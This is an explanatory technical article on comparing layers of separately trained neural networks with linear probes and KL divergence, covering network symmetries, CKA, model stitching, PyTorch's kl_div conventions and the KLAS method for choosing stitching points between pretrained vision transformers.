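# Comparing separately trained neural networks with linear probes and KL divergence

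## Layers, linear probes and KL divergence

One way to compare the layers of two separately trained neural networks is to train a linear probe, a small classifier, on a layer of each. Both probes get the same inputs and the same labels to predict, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. The method compares predictions because comparing the layers' values directly, number by number, fails. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a score of this kind to choose where to join pretrained image classifiers.

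### Why two networks share no coordinates

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It usually multiplies the input list by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The numbers that a layer returns for an input are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit. For n inputs, the activations of a layer with p units form an n × p table, called the layer's representation of those inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

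Training starts from random weights. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starts, may end up about equally accurate, but nothing in the training ties unit 17 of one to unit 17 of the other. A little algebra shows how much freedom there is. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2,$$

and a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the entries of a list. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{-1}$. Because σ treats every entry alike, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, so the hidden activations come out as $Ph$. The next layer's $P^{-1}$ then puts them back in order, and $y$ is the same for every input. If an image produced the hidden activations (3, 0) before the change, it produces (0, 3) afterwards, and a comparison of entries would report a large difference between two networks that compute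 the same function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the number of such relabellings as at least $\prod_l n_l!$ for hidden layers of widths $n_l$. A single layer of ten units already has 3,628,800.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways besides reordering units that one can change the weights without changing the network's function, which depend on the choice of σ. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. With tanh, one can flip the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. With no nonlinearity, one can multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and absorb the inverse into the next layer's weights.

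Rotations do not always preserve a network's output, because rotating a vector and then applying ReLU does not generally give the same result as applying ReLU and then rotating. But in a transformer, the design behind current language models, the vector that passes from block to block comes out of a linear map and can be rotated without changing the model's output, even though every number in the vector may change. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches the argument. The weights that write to this vector are multiplied by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection), and the weights that read from it apply the inverse. The normalization step between them, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation does not change. Inside each block, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the input weights cancel $Q$ before the nonlinearity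 and the output projection restores it.

These are exact symmetries of a single function, and two trained networks never compute exactly the same function, but the practical result is much the same. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) took pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their random start and fed the activations of one directly into the later layers of the other. They measured the cross-entropy between the joined network's predictions and those of the intact second network, a loss that is small when the two sets of probabilities agree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the loss averaged 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20, with a wide spread. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would score ln 10, or about 2.30, in natural logarithms. The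 joined networks did far worse than that because they made confident predictions that were wrong.

### The linear probe

Two such networks have no units in common, but they can have labels in common. A linear probe turns the activations $h$ of one layer into probabilities over labels:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}.$$

The matrix $W$ has a row for each label, so $Wh + b$ is a list of scores, one per label, known as logits. The softmax makes them positive and scales them to sum to one, which gives the probe distribution for that input. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy on labelled examples, which here is the average of −ln of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Since the problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

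Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the layers of a single network. They used the probes to measure how linearly separable the classes are at each layer, that is, how well flat boundaries can sort the activations by class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks and 31% after the last, with one tiny reversal along the way. This regularity surprised them, because the training loss directly encourages linear separability only at the final layer. Probes could also expose a fault that was not apparent from the loss. A deliberately over-deep network with a shortcut past its first half trained successfully, but the probes showed no useful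 signal in the bypassed half.

When probe error falls from one layer to the next, the information about the label has taken a more usable form, but its amount has not grown. By the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to somebody standing in front of the lion. A low probe error also does not show that the network has learned anything. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%.

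Linear probes are useful for comparing two networks because an invertible linear change to the activations doesn't affect the best predictions a probe can make. If $h$ is replaced by $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ gives exactly the predictions it gave before. The units can therefore be reordered, rotated or stretched without changing the result, though in practice early stopping or a penalty on large weights makes this only approximately true. The probe's outputs also have the same meaning for every network, since the third entry is always the probability of the third label. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that this alignment allows classifier outputs in general to be compared directly, unlike hidden activations.

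### KL divergence

Let $p$ and $q$ be two probe distributions for the same input, over the same K labels. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

When labels occur with probabilities $p$ and are forecast with probabilities $q$, the surprise at each label is −ln of its forecast probability. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average extra surprise from forecasting with $q$ instead of $p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It equals the cross-entropy of $q$ relative to $p$ minus the entropy of $p$. When $p$ puts all its weight on one correct label, its entropy is zero, so the cross-entropy loss that trains a probe is itself the KL divergence from the true label to the probe's prediction.

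KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Unlike a distance, it depends on the order of the distributions. If one probe assigns two labels the probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the other assigns $q = (0.99, 0.01)$, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 1.61 nats and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.64. KL divergence also has no upper limit. Changing $q$ to (0.9999, 0.0001) raises the first figure to 3.91, although the second can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while $p$ stays the same. The divergence between two probe distributions is always finite because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. The divergence score averages this quantity over held-out inputs, so it can be strongly affected by a few inputs where one probe assigns almost no probability to a label that the other considers reasonably probable.

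### Four meanings of "similar"

The score compares predictions made by probes. People who compare networks often want to know something else, and "similar" can mean at least four different things.

In one sense, two layers hold the same information if each layer's activations can be computed from the other's by some function, however complicated. This is a weak condition, because any reversible scrambling of a layer's activations preserves all their information but may leave a linear probe unable to extract it.

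They may have the same geometry, so that inputs which lie close together in one layer lie close together in the other. This is representational similarity, and its standard measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks. It needs no labels. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers on the same n inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The linear version is

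$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, one tabulates how similar every pair of inputs is within each layer, then measures how well the two tabulations agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer, or rescaling all of it by one factor, does not change the result. Stretching some directions more than others does. Put four inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and multiply the first unit by ten: the CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.71, although a probe need only divide one column of weights by ten to predict as before.

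Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to respond to such stretches because networks trained from different initializations tend to agree on which directions are large, which makes scale informative. They also proved that an index that ignores every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs. For the same reason, a linear probe on such a representation can fit any labelling of its training inputs, so it needs to be scored on held-out inputs.

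Networks can also be compared by how well their predictions agree, which is called functional similarity. Klabunde and colleagues describe how loosely this is tied to representational geometry. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different representations can still give the same outputs, and networks that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They then found larger networks that computed exactly the same function while their tables of pairwise similarities were nearly uncorrelated, and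 others that computed different functions but had highly correlated tables. They picked these toy networks to demonstrate that such mismatches are possible, so the results don't establish how often they occur.

Last, two layers may be interchangeable parts: the rest of one network can run on the activations of the other, given a simple translation. This is compatibility, and the test for it is stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015. Write a network as a chain of layers, $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, with $f_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ layers and $f_{>i}$ for the remainder, and likewise for a second network $g$. Stitching layer $i$ of the source $f$ to layer $j$ of the target $g$ produces the network

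$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i},$$

in which both halves stay frozen and only the stitching layer $T$ is new. $T$ is usually an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, so that it can translate between coordinates but do little computing of its own. Some such map is necessary: as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out, plugging one network directly into another fails even when the two differ only by a permutation of units. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, distinguish two ways of fitting $T$. Direct matching brings $T(f_{\le i}(x))$ as close as possible to the target's own activations $g_{\le j}(x)$ and ignores the labels. Task loss matching trains $T$ so that the joined network predicts the labels well. Either way, the usual yardstick is the accuracy of the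 joined network relative to that of $g$.

A linear probe and a stitching layer both apply a simple map to a frozen layer. The probe predicts the labels directly, while the stitching layer feeds the rest of a nonlinear network, which may depend on features that no linear readout uses. Bansal and colleagues criticize probes for this reason. They argue that an early layer does badly under a linear probe however good it is, and that probe accuracy doesn't directly measure whether another network could use the layer. Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless maintain that a low KL divergence between probe distributions captures both representational and functional similarity, and they use it to choose their joins.

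## How the divergence score is computed

Computing a divergence score requires two trained networks and one set of labelled inputs, with part of the set used to train the probes and the rest held out for the comparison. Sanyal and colleagues computed scores mainly for two families of image classifiers, Swin and DeiT, each with a tiny, a small and a base version. Both families are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a separate vector, or token.

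### From two frozen networks to a table of scores

The first two steps are to freeze both networks and attach a linear probe to the output of every block (a group of layers that the design repeats). Probes on wider blocks take more inputs, but every probe outputs one score per label, or 1,000 scores on ImageNet. A probe on a block with 1,024 channels therefore has 1,024 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases.

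All the probes learn to predict the same labels from the same training images. Training them one at a time would require running every image through the frozen network again for each probe. Sanyal and colleagues avoid this with a wrapper called ProbeNet, which runs the network on the images once with gradient computation switched off, stores the activations of all the blocks, and passes each block's activations to its own probe. The probes share no weights and the network never changes, so updating one probe cannot affect another. Training them together should therefore produce the same probes as training them separately on the same batches. Sanyal and colleagues report that training all 24 probes for Swin-B, the base version, took 0.25 GPU-days, compared with six GPU-days for 24 separate runs. The probes converged by the fourth pass through the training data.

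Next, the held-out images go through both networks. For an image $x$, let $P_i^f(x)$ be the probe distribution after block $i$ of the source $f$, and $P_j^g(x)$ the one after block $j$ of the target $g$. The divergence score for this pair of blocks is

$$\Theta(i,j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_v|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_i^f(x) \,\|\, P_j^g(x)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_v$ is the held-out set and $|\mathcal{D}_v|$ the number of inputs in it. The comparison happens image by image. Two probes that each label a tenth of the images "cat" will still get a high score if they confidently choose different images.

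Sanyal and colleagues took both the probes' training images and the held-out images from ImageNet's official training set, and kept the official validation set for measuring the accuracy of the joined networks. The held-out images were new to the probes, but the networks themselves may have been trained on some of them.

Repeating the calculation for every $i$ and $j$ fills a table with a row for each block of one network and a column for each block of the other. The number of probes grows with the total number of blocks, while the number of table entries grows with the product of the two networks' block counts. Three DeiT networks of 12 blocks each need 36 probes, which give scores for 432 pairs of blocks. The three Swin networks have 12, 24 and 24 blocks, so 60 probes cover 1,152 pairs. Once the probe distributions are stored, computing another entry takes only some arithmetic, with no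 stitching layer to train. The last block doesn't need a probe because the network's own classifier already outputs probabilities over the labels. Sanyal and colleagues use those probabilities to decide which networks to pair before they look at individual blocks.

### Two images worked by hand

Suppose that there are three labels and only two held-out images, A and B. Write $P$ for the source's probe distribution and $Q$ for the target's. On image A, let $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. Then

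$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.1079 - 0.0811 + 0 = 0.0268 \text{ nats}.$$

The total is never negative, even when some of its terms are. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.0291, so the direction makes little difference here.

On image B, let $P = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and $Q = (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001)$. Both probes give the first label 98% and differ only in how they divide the remaining 2%:

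$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0 + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.0199} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} = -0.0069 + 0.0461 = 0.0392 \text{ nats}.$$

By this measure, the probes disagree more about image B than about image A, even though no probability differs by more than one percentage point on B and two differ by ten points on A. This is because of the third label on B. Each term of the sum is a probability times the logarithm of a ratio, and for this label the ratio is 100. Its probability under $P$ is only 0.01, but ln 100 is 4.6, so its term is larger than the total.

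In the other direction, the same label has a weight of 0.0001 and contributes −0.0005. The second label contributes almost all of the rest, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.0132. So $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is sensitive to labels to which the source's probe assigns some probability and the target's probe assigns almost none, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is largely insensitive to them.

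Cruder measures give different results. Klabunde and colleagues list several in their survey. The simplest is the share of inputs on which the top labels differ, which is zero here because both probes rank the first label highest for both images. Another is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. This is 0.1 for image A and 0.0099 for image B, so by this measure the probes are about ten times closer on B. KL divergence is thus very sensitive to very small probabilities, which depend a good deal on how long and how strictly one trains the probes.

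| Measure, in nats | Image A | Image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | 0.0268 | 0.0392 | 0.0330 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ | 0.0291 | 0.0132 | 0.0212 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, divided by the number of labels as well | 0.0089 | 0.0131 | 0.0110 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0070 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 |

The divergence score for this pair of blocks is the average in the first row, 0.0330 nats. The other rows show the values that other conventions would give for the same four probe distributions.

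### Direction and averaging

Sanyal and colleagues put the source's distribution first in the KL divergence, following the order in which the networks are joined. Their source is always the smaller network, because in earlier stitching experiments, joining a small network to a larger one trained more stably and performed better than the reverse. The target's distribution could also reasonably come first, since by convention the reference distribution precedes the approximation, and the target's later layers have to keep working in the joined network. Research on language models often uses that order. For example, the tuned lens, a kind of probe described below, is trained to minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,q_{\text{probe}})$, with the model's final output as the reference.

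Software can reverse the direction without the user noticing. PyTorch's `kl_div` function takes log-probabilities as its first argument, `input`, and has a second argument called `target`. According to the *KLDivLoss* documentation, the function computes the divergence from `target` to `input`, which reverses the order used in mathematical notation. Someone who enters the source network's distribution first and the target network's second will therefore get $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is 0.0132 on image B, instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is 0.0392.

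Another problem is that the default averaging makes the score too small. Under the default setting, "mean", the function divides the total by the number of inputs times the number of labels. This makes the score three times too small with three labels and a thousand times too small with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* warns that "mean" doesn't return the true KL divergence and recommends "batchmean", which divides by the number of inputs only. In the forum thread *KLDiv loss reduction*, a user quoted a warning message that "mean" would change to match "batchmean" in the next major release, but the documentation still describes the old behaviour as the default.

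Dividing every score by the same constant does not change which pair of blocks has the lowest score or the ratio of two scores, but it matters when judging whether a particular value is small. For the last blocks of their networks, Sanyal and colleagues report divergences from 0.000238 (tiny and base Swin networks) to 0.00463 (small and base). Their formula divides only by the number of inputs, but they do not state which software setting produced the figures. If 0.000238 is a true average in nats, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions with a given KL divergence can be, implies that the probabilities the two networks assign to any label differ by at most about one percentage point on average. That would be remarkably close agreement for networks of such different sizes. If the software also divided by the 1,000 labels, the true value is about 0.24 nats, which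 seems more plausible. Until someone checks the code, it would be unwise to compare these values with KL divergences from other work.

### Positions and labels

The formula assumes that each probe gives one distribution per image, but a block of an image network usually outputs a vector at every position of a grid. Alain and Bengio ran into this problem with Inception v3, an image classifier whose early layers have a few million activations per image. A probe on all of them would take up gigabytes and could easily overfit, so they trained each probe on a fixed random subset. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over height and width, which leaves one number per channel. In vision transformers, a special class token gathers information from the whole image, and a probe can use that token alone as its input. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*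 (2025) describes this option along with several learned forms of pooling.

Sanyal and colleagues use 1 × 1 convolutions as probes, which apply the same linear map at every position. They do not state how they combine the positions into one distribution per image, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the activations before the probe gives the same result as averaging the logits after it, because the probe is affine, but averaging the probabilities gives a different result. For example, with two labels and two positions, the logits might be (4, 0) at one position and (0, 0) at the other. The averaged logits are (2, 0), which the softmax converts to probabilities of (0.88, 0.12). Applying the softmax first gives (0.98, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.74, 0.26).

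If the two blocks have matching grids, one could also skip pooling, compute a KL divergence at each position and average the results. Because KL divergence is convex, this score is never lower than the one from averaging the probabilities over positions first. PyTorch's "batchmean" divides only by the size of the first dimension. If the positions have their own dimension, the function sums over them, and a 7 × 7 grid makes the score 49 times as large as the average.

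The score also depends on the choice of labels, because it can only reflect differences between the networks that bear on those labels. Alain and Bengio point out that probes need not predict the classes on which the network was trained, and any other labelling of the inputs will do. Suppose we merge the second and third labels in the worked example by adding their probabilities. On image B both probe distributions become (0.98, 0.02), and the divergence falls from 0.0392 to zero. On image A it falls from 0.0268 to 0.0216. Merging labels can never increase a KL divergence, so a coarse set of labels tends to make networks look more alike. Probes trained on the merged labels from the start may give slightly different probabilities from these sums.

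### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

According to Klabunde and colleagues, the usual choice for comparing the outputs of two classifiers is not KL divergence but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

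One then averages over the inputs, as with the divergence score. The result stays the same if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Since $M$ is at least half of $P$ for every label, no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. On image B, $M$ is (0.98, 0.01495, 0.00505), and the ratio for the third label drops from 100 to 1.98.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0070 nats for image A and 0.0041 nats for image B, so the disagreement is larger on image A by this measure, whereas it is larger on image B by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$. Switching measures could therefore change which pairs of blocks are chosen.

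The Jensen–Shannon values are smaller overall because of how the measure is defined, not because the networks agree more closely. When two distributions are close, each is half as far from $M$ as from the other. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence. For image A, the KL divergence is 0.0268, and a quarter of that is 0.0067, close to the actual Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0070.

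*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, includes an extra factor of one half in the average over inputs. If the divergence in its formula already has its usual definition, the resulting values are half those from the formula above. The paper uses these values only to compute rank correlations, which the factor does not affect.

Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, it hardly distinguishes between confident and extremely confident disagreement. If one probe outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.64. If the outputs become (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999), the KL divergence roughly doubles to 9.2, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.69. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on how far one trusts the probes' confidence.

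### Next tokens as labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. A probe on one of its layers can do the same task. Each token serves as the label for the position before it, so the text needs no annotation. The number of labels is the size of the vocabulary, and the score averages over token positions instead of images. Sanyal and colleagues used next-token probes to choose joins between two Llama 3.2 models, which have about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and share a vocabulary. If two models split text into tokens differently, their probes have no common list of labels, and the KL divergence between their outputs is undefined until someone constructs a mapping between the two vocabularies.

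As with positions in an image, one has to choose which tokens' activations to use. For classifying whole texts, Klabunde and colleagues used the activations at a special classification token in the older language model BERT and at the last token in the newer SmolLM2. They also separately tried the mean activation over all tokens.

Next-token probes are large. If the activations have 2,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one probe has 200 million weights, and every layer needs its own probe. The logit lens needs less computation because it trains nothing. It skips the remaining layers and sends an intermediate layer's activations straight to the model's final normalization and output matrix. This works only to the extent that the intermediate layer already uses the same coordinates as the final layer. In an example in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the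 Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

That paper introduced the tuned lens as a remedy. As *LatentLens* (2026) sets out, it first adjusts the activations $h$ with a learned affine map,

$$\hat{h} = h + Wh + b,$$

and then decodes $\hat{h}$ with the model's own output matrix. $W$ starts at zero, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. With activations of 2,000 entries, $W$ has 4 million weights instead of 200 million. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adopts the tuned lens because its predictions are more faithful than those of the logit lens, particularly in early layers. The advantage doesn't carry over everywhere. *LatentLens* tested both on the image tokens of models that combine a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one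 combination and lowered it in the other three.

A tuned lens also has a different training target from a linear probe. The probe learns to predict the actual next token, while the tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final distribution, including its mistakes. A divergence score from tuned lenses would therefore compare the two models' final predictions, as far as they can be read from the chosen layers. Two layers that support equally good predictions of the text could still get a high score if the models' final outputs differ.

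Large vocabularies make the problem of image B worse, because almost every token has a tiny probability. Storing all the probabilities for every layer and position also takes a lot of space, so researchers sometimes keep only the largest. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) compares each layer of a language model with its last layer and keeps the top 256 tokens from each. It gives a token that appears in only one list a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the other, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This floor can inflate a token's contribution to the divergence. Before rescaling, a token with a probability of 0.01 in the first distribution and 10⁻⁹ in the second contributes 0.16 nats. If its actual probability in the second was 0.0001, it should contribute 0.046 nats.

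Rounding can also make the score infinite. In exact arithmetic a softmax never outputs zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero. In 16-bit half precision this happens once a token's logit is about 17 below the largest. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses the logit lens to compare next-token distributions for pairs of ambiguous words. Some of its KL divergences in the final layers of Llama were non-finite, possibly because of this rounding, so the analysis had to use ranks, which preserve the order of the values but not their size. Computing the log-probabilities directly from the logits, as PyTorch recommends, avoids most such failures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence remains finite even when a probability is zero, because the average of two distributions is zero only where both are.

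## A test of the score: choosing where to join pretrained networks

Developers often release an image classifier in only a few sizes. DeiT's tiny, small and base versions need about 1.3, 4.6 and 17.6 billion arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per image, so a device limited to 11 billion has to run the small version and leave more than half its capacity unused. Stitching can fill such gaps by joining early blocks of the small version to later blocks of the base version. The resulting network needs an intermediate amount of computation and often has intermediate accuracy. But two networks of 12 blocks each offer 144 pairs of blocks to join, and testing a join normally requires training it. Sanyal and colleagues designed KLAS to choose joins from divergence scores instead, so their experiments test fairly directly whether low scores predict good joins.

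### SN-Net's rules of thumb

KLAS modifies SN-Net, which Pan, Cai and Zhuang introduced in *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023). SN-Net connects pretrained networks with stitching layers that apply one linear map at every position of the image grid. Direct matching on 100 training images gives each stitching layer its starting values. The joined networks then train together for 50 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images, and each step updates one network drawn at random. For DeiT, this took about 110 GPU-hours and produced 71 networks, including the three originals, that share one set of weights. One of them, with six blocks from the small version and six from the base version, uses 11.2 GFLOPs and labels 81.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 79.5% for the small version and 81.9% for the base version.

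SN-Net chooses its joins by fixed rules, without measuring how similar the layers are. It joins only networks that are adjacent in size, so it joins tiny to small and small to base, but never tiny to base. The smaller network always comes first, as it does in KLAS. SN-Net pairs blocks by depth. If the networks are equally deep, it joins each block to the block at the same depth or one close to it. Otherwise, it matches each block of the shallower network to several blocks of the deeper one. In Swin, which groups its blocks into stages that work at different image resolutions, SN-Net also joins only blocks from the same stage.

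Pan and colleagues tested the neighbour rule on DeiT by allowing every combination, which gave 732 networks instead of 71. Most of the extra networks were no better than those made by joining neighbours. On Swin, however, Sanyal and colleagues joined the tiny version directly to the base version and gained up to 0.9 percentage points of accuracy over the chain through the small version, with the same amount of computation. They still paired blocks by SN-Net's rule. They want a measurement because a rule that suits one family can fail in another.

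Csiszárik and colleagues had already found that CKA, an obvious candidate, does not necessarily indicate how well a joined network performs. In one experiment, they joined a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower the CKA at the join while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Choosing the models, then the layers

KLAS uses KL divergence twice. To decide which networks to join, it compares the final outputs of each pair in a family and favours the pairs with the lowest divergence. To decide where to join them, it computes a ratio for each pair of blocks:

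$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\Theta(P_i^f, P_j^g)}{\Theta(P_j^g, P_{j+1}^g)}.$$

The numerator is the divergence score between block $i$ of the source and block $j$ of the target. The denominator is the same score between block $j$ and the next block of the target. Lower ratios are better.

Sanyal and colleagues treat the numerator as an estimate of how much work the stitching layer would have to do. They treat the denominator as a measure of capacity, because they expect block $j+1$ to handle activations that do not quite fit better if it normally changes the predictions a lot.

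Suppose one join has a divergence score of 0.30, and the target's next block changes the probe distributions by 0.10. The ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3. A second join enters the target at a different block. Its score is higher, 0.40, but the next block there changes the distributions by 0.40, so the ratio is 1. KLAS ranks the second join above the first despite its higher raw divergence, because that divergence is smaller relative to the change the next block normally makes.

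The denominator depends only on the target block, so dividing by it cannot change which source block scores best for a given target block. It matters only when comparing joins that enter the target at different blocks.

The assumption about capacity is less secure. A block learns to make its large change on its own network's activations. It may be good at correcting unfamiliar activations or unusually sensitive to them, and the denominator is the same in both cases.

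KLAS groups the possible joins into buckets by compute, with 20 buckets for Swin. From each bucket it takes the join with the lowest ratio and any others within 5% of it. It does this, rather than keep the lowest ratios overall, to spread the selected networks over the whole range of compute budgets. In the example, the first join has a ratio of 3. If both joins are in the same bucket and the lowest ratio there is 1, the cutoff is 1.05 and KLAS drops the first join. If the first join is the only one in its bucket, KLAS keeps it.

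The selected networks then train together for 50 epochs using SN-Net's settings. The whole procedure, including the probes, took 16 hours on eight GPUs for Swin.

### Results on image models

On Swin, KLAS did better than SN-Net and four other selection measures:

| Selection method | Overlap with reference joins | Area under the curve | Correlation with accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLAS | 88.9% | 0.8950 | 0.84 |
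| SN-Net's rules | 61.1% | 0.8345 | not given |
| CKA | 5.5% | 0.8124 | 0.28 |
| Direct matching error | 33.3% | 0.7642 | not given |
| Mean squared error | 27.8% | 0.7564 | 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.2% | 0.8023 | not given |

The reference joins in the first column come from the successful experiment that joined Swin's tiny version directly to its base version. The second column measures the area under a curve of accuracy against normalized cost, so a method scores well if its networks are accurate at every budget. For the third, Sanyal and colleagues correlated the ratio, or the competing measure, with the accuracy that each joined network lost relative to the target. Correlating the ranks instead of the values gave 0.81 for the ratio and 0.21 for CKA. CKA is higher for more similar layers, so its correlation with accuracy loss should be negative if it predicts good joins. The reported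 figure is positive, presumably because its sign was reversed.

The improvements over SN-Net were much smaller in other tests. Sanyal and colleagues report that the area rose by 0.06 for Swin on ImageNet, but by only 0.012 for DeiT, 0.006 for LeViT (another transformer family) and 0.014 for ResNet, a convolutional family. The gain was 0.002 for joining a ResNet-18 to the tiny version of Swin, which has a different design. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the gain was 0.014 for Swin and 0.008 for LeViT.

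They also joined a ResNet-18 to Swin's base version and compared the results with cascades, in which the large network processes an image only when the small one's confidence is low. The joined networks were 2 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate for similar amounts of computation. However, they had extra training that the cascades didn't, and the most computationally demanding one uses 17.1 GFLOPs, compared with 15.4 for Swin's base version alone.

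### Where the improvement comes from

KLAS changes both which models are joined and at which layers. To isolate the effect of the layers, Sanyal and colleagues applied the ratio to the same model pairs that SN-Net uses. The area rose from 0.835 to 0.842 for Swin (a gain of 0.007) and from 0.731 to 0.743 for DeiT (a gain of 0.012). At face value, about 0.053 of Swin's total gain of 0.06 came from joining the tiny version directly to the base version. Final-layer divergence, which needs no probes, guided that choice.

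The gain from layer choice is also close in size to the effects of settings that have little to do with similarity. Reducing the number of cost buckets from 20 to 10 lowered Swin's area by 0.0048. The 5% cutoff mattered less, since cutoffs between 1% and 10% gave areas from 0.8931 to 0.8950. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to judge whether the 0.007 gain would appear again in a second training run.

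The gain is small partly because the two methods choose many of the same joins. SN-Net also chose 40 of the 66 joins that KLAS chose for DeiT, and 28 of the 38 for Swin. Divergence scores are generally lowest between blocks at similar depths, which is where SN-Net's rule puts its joins.

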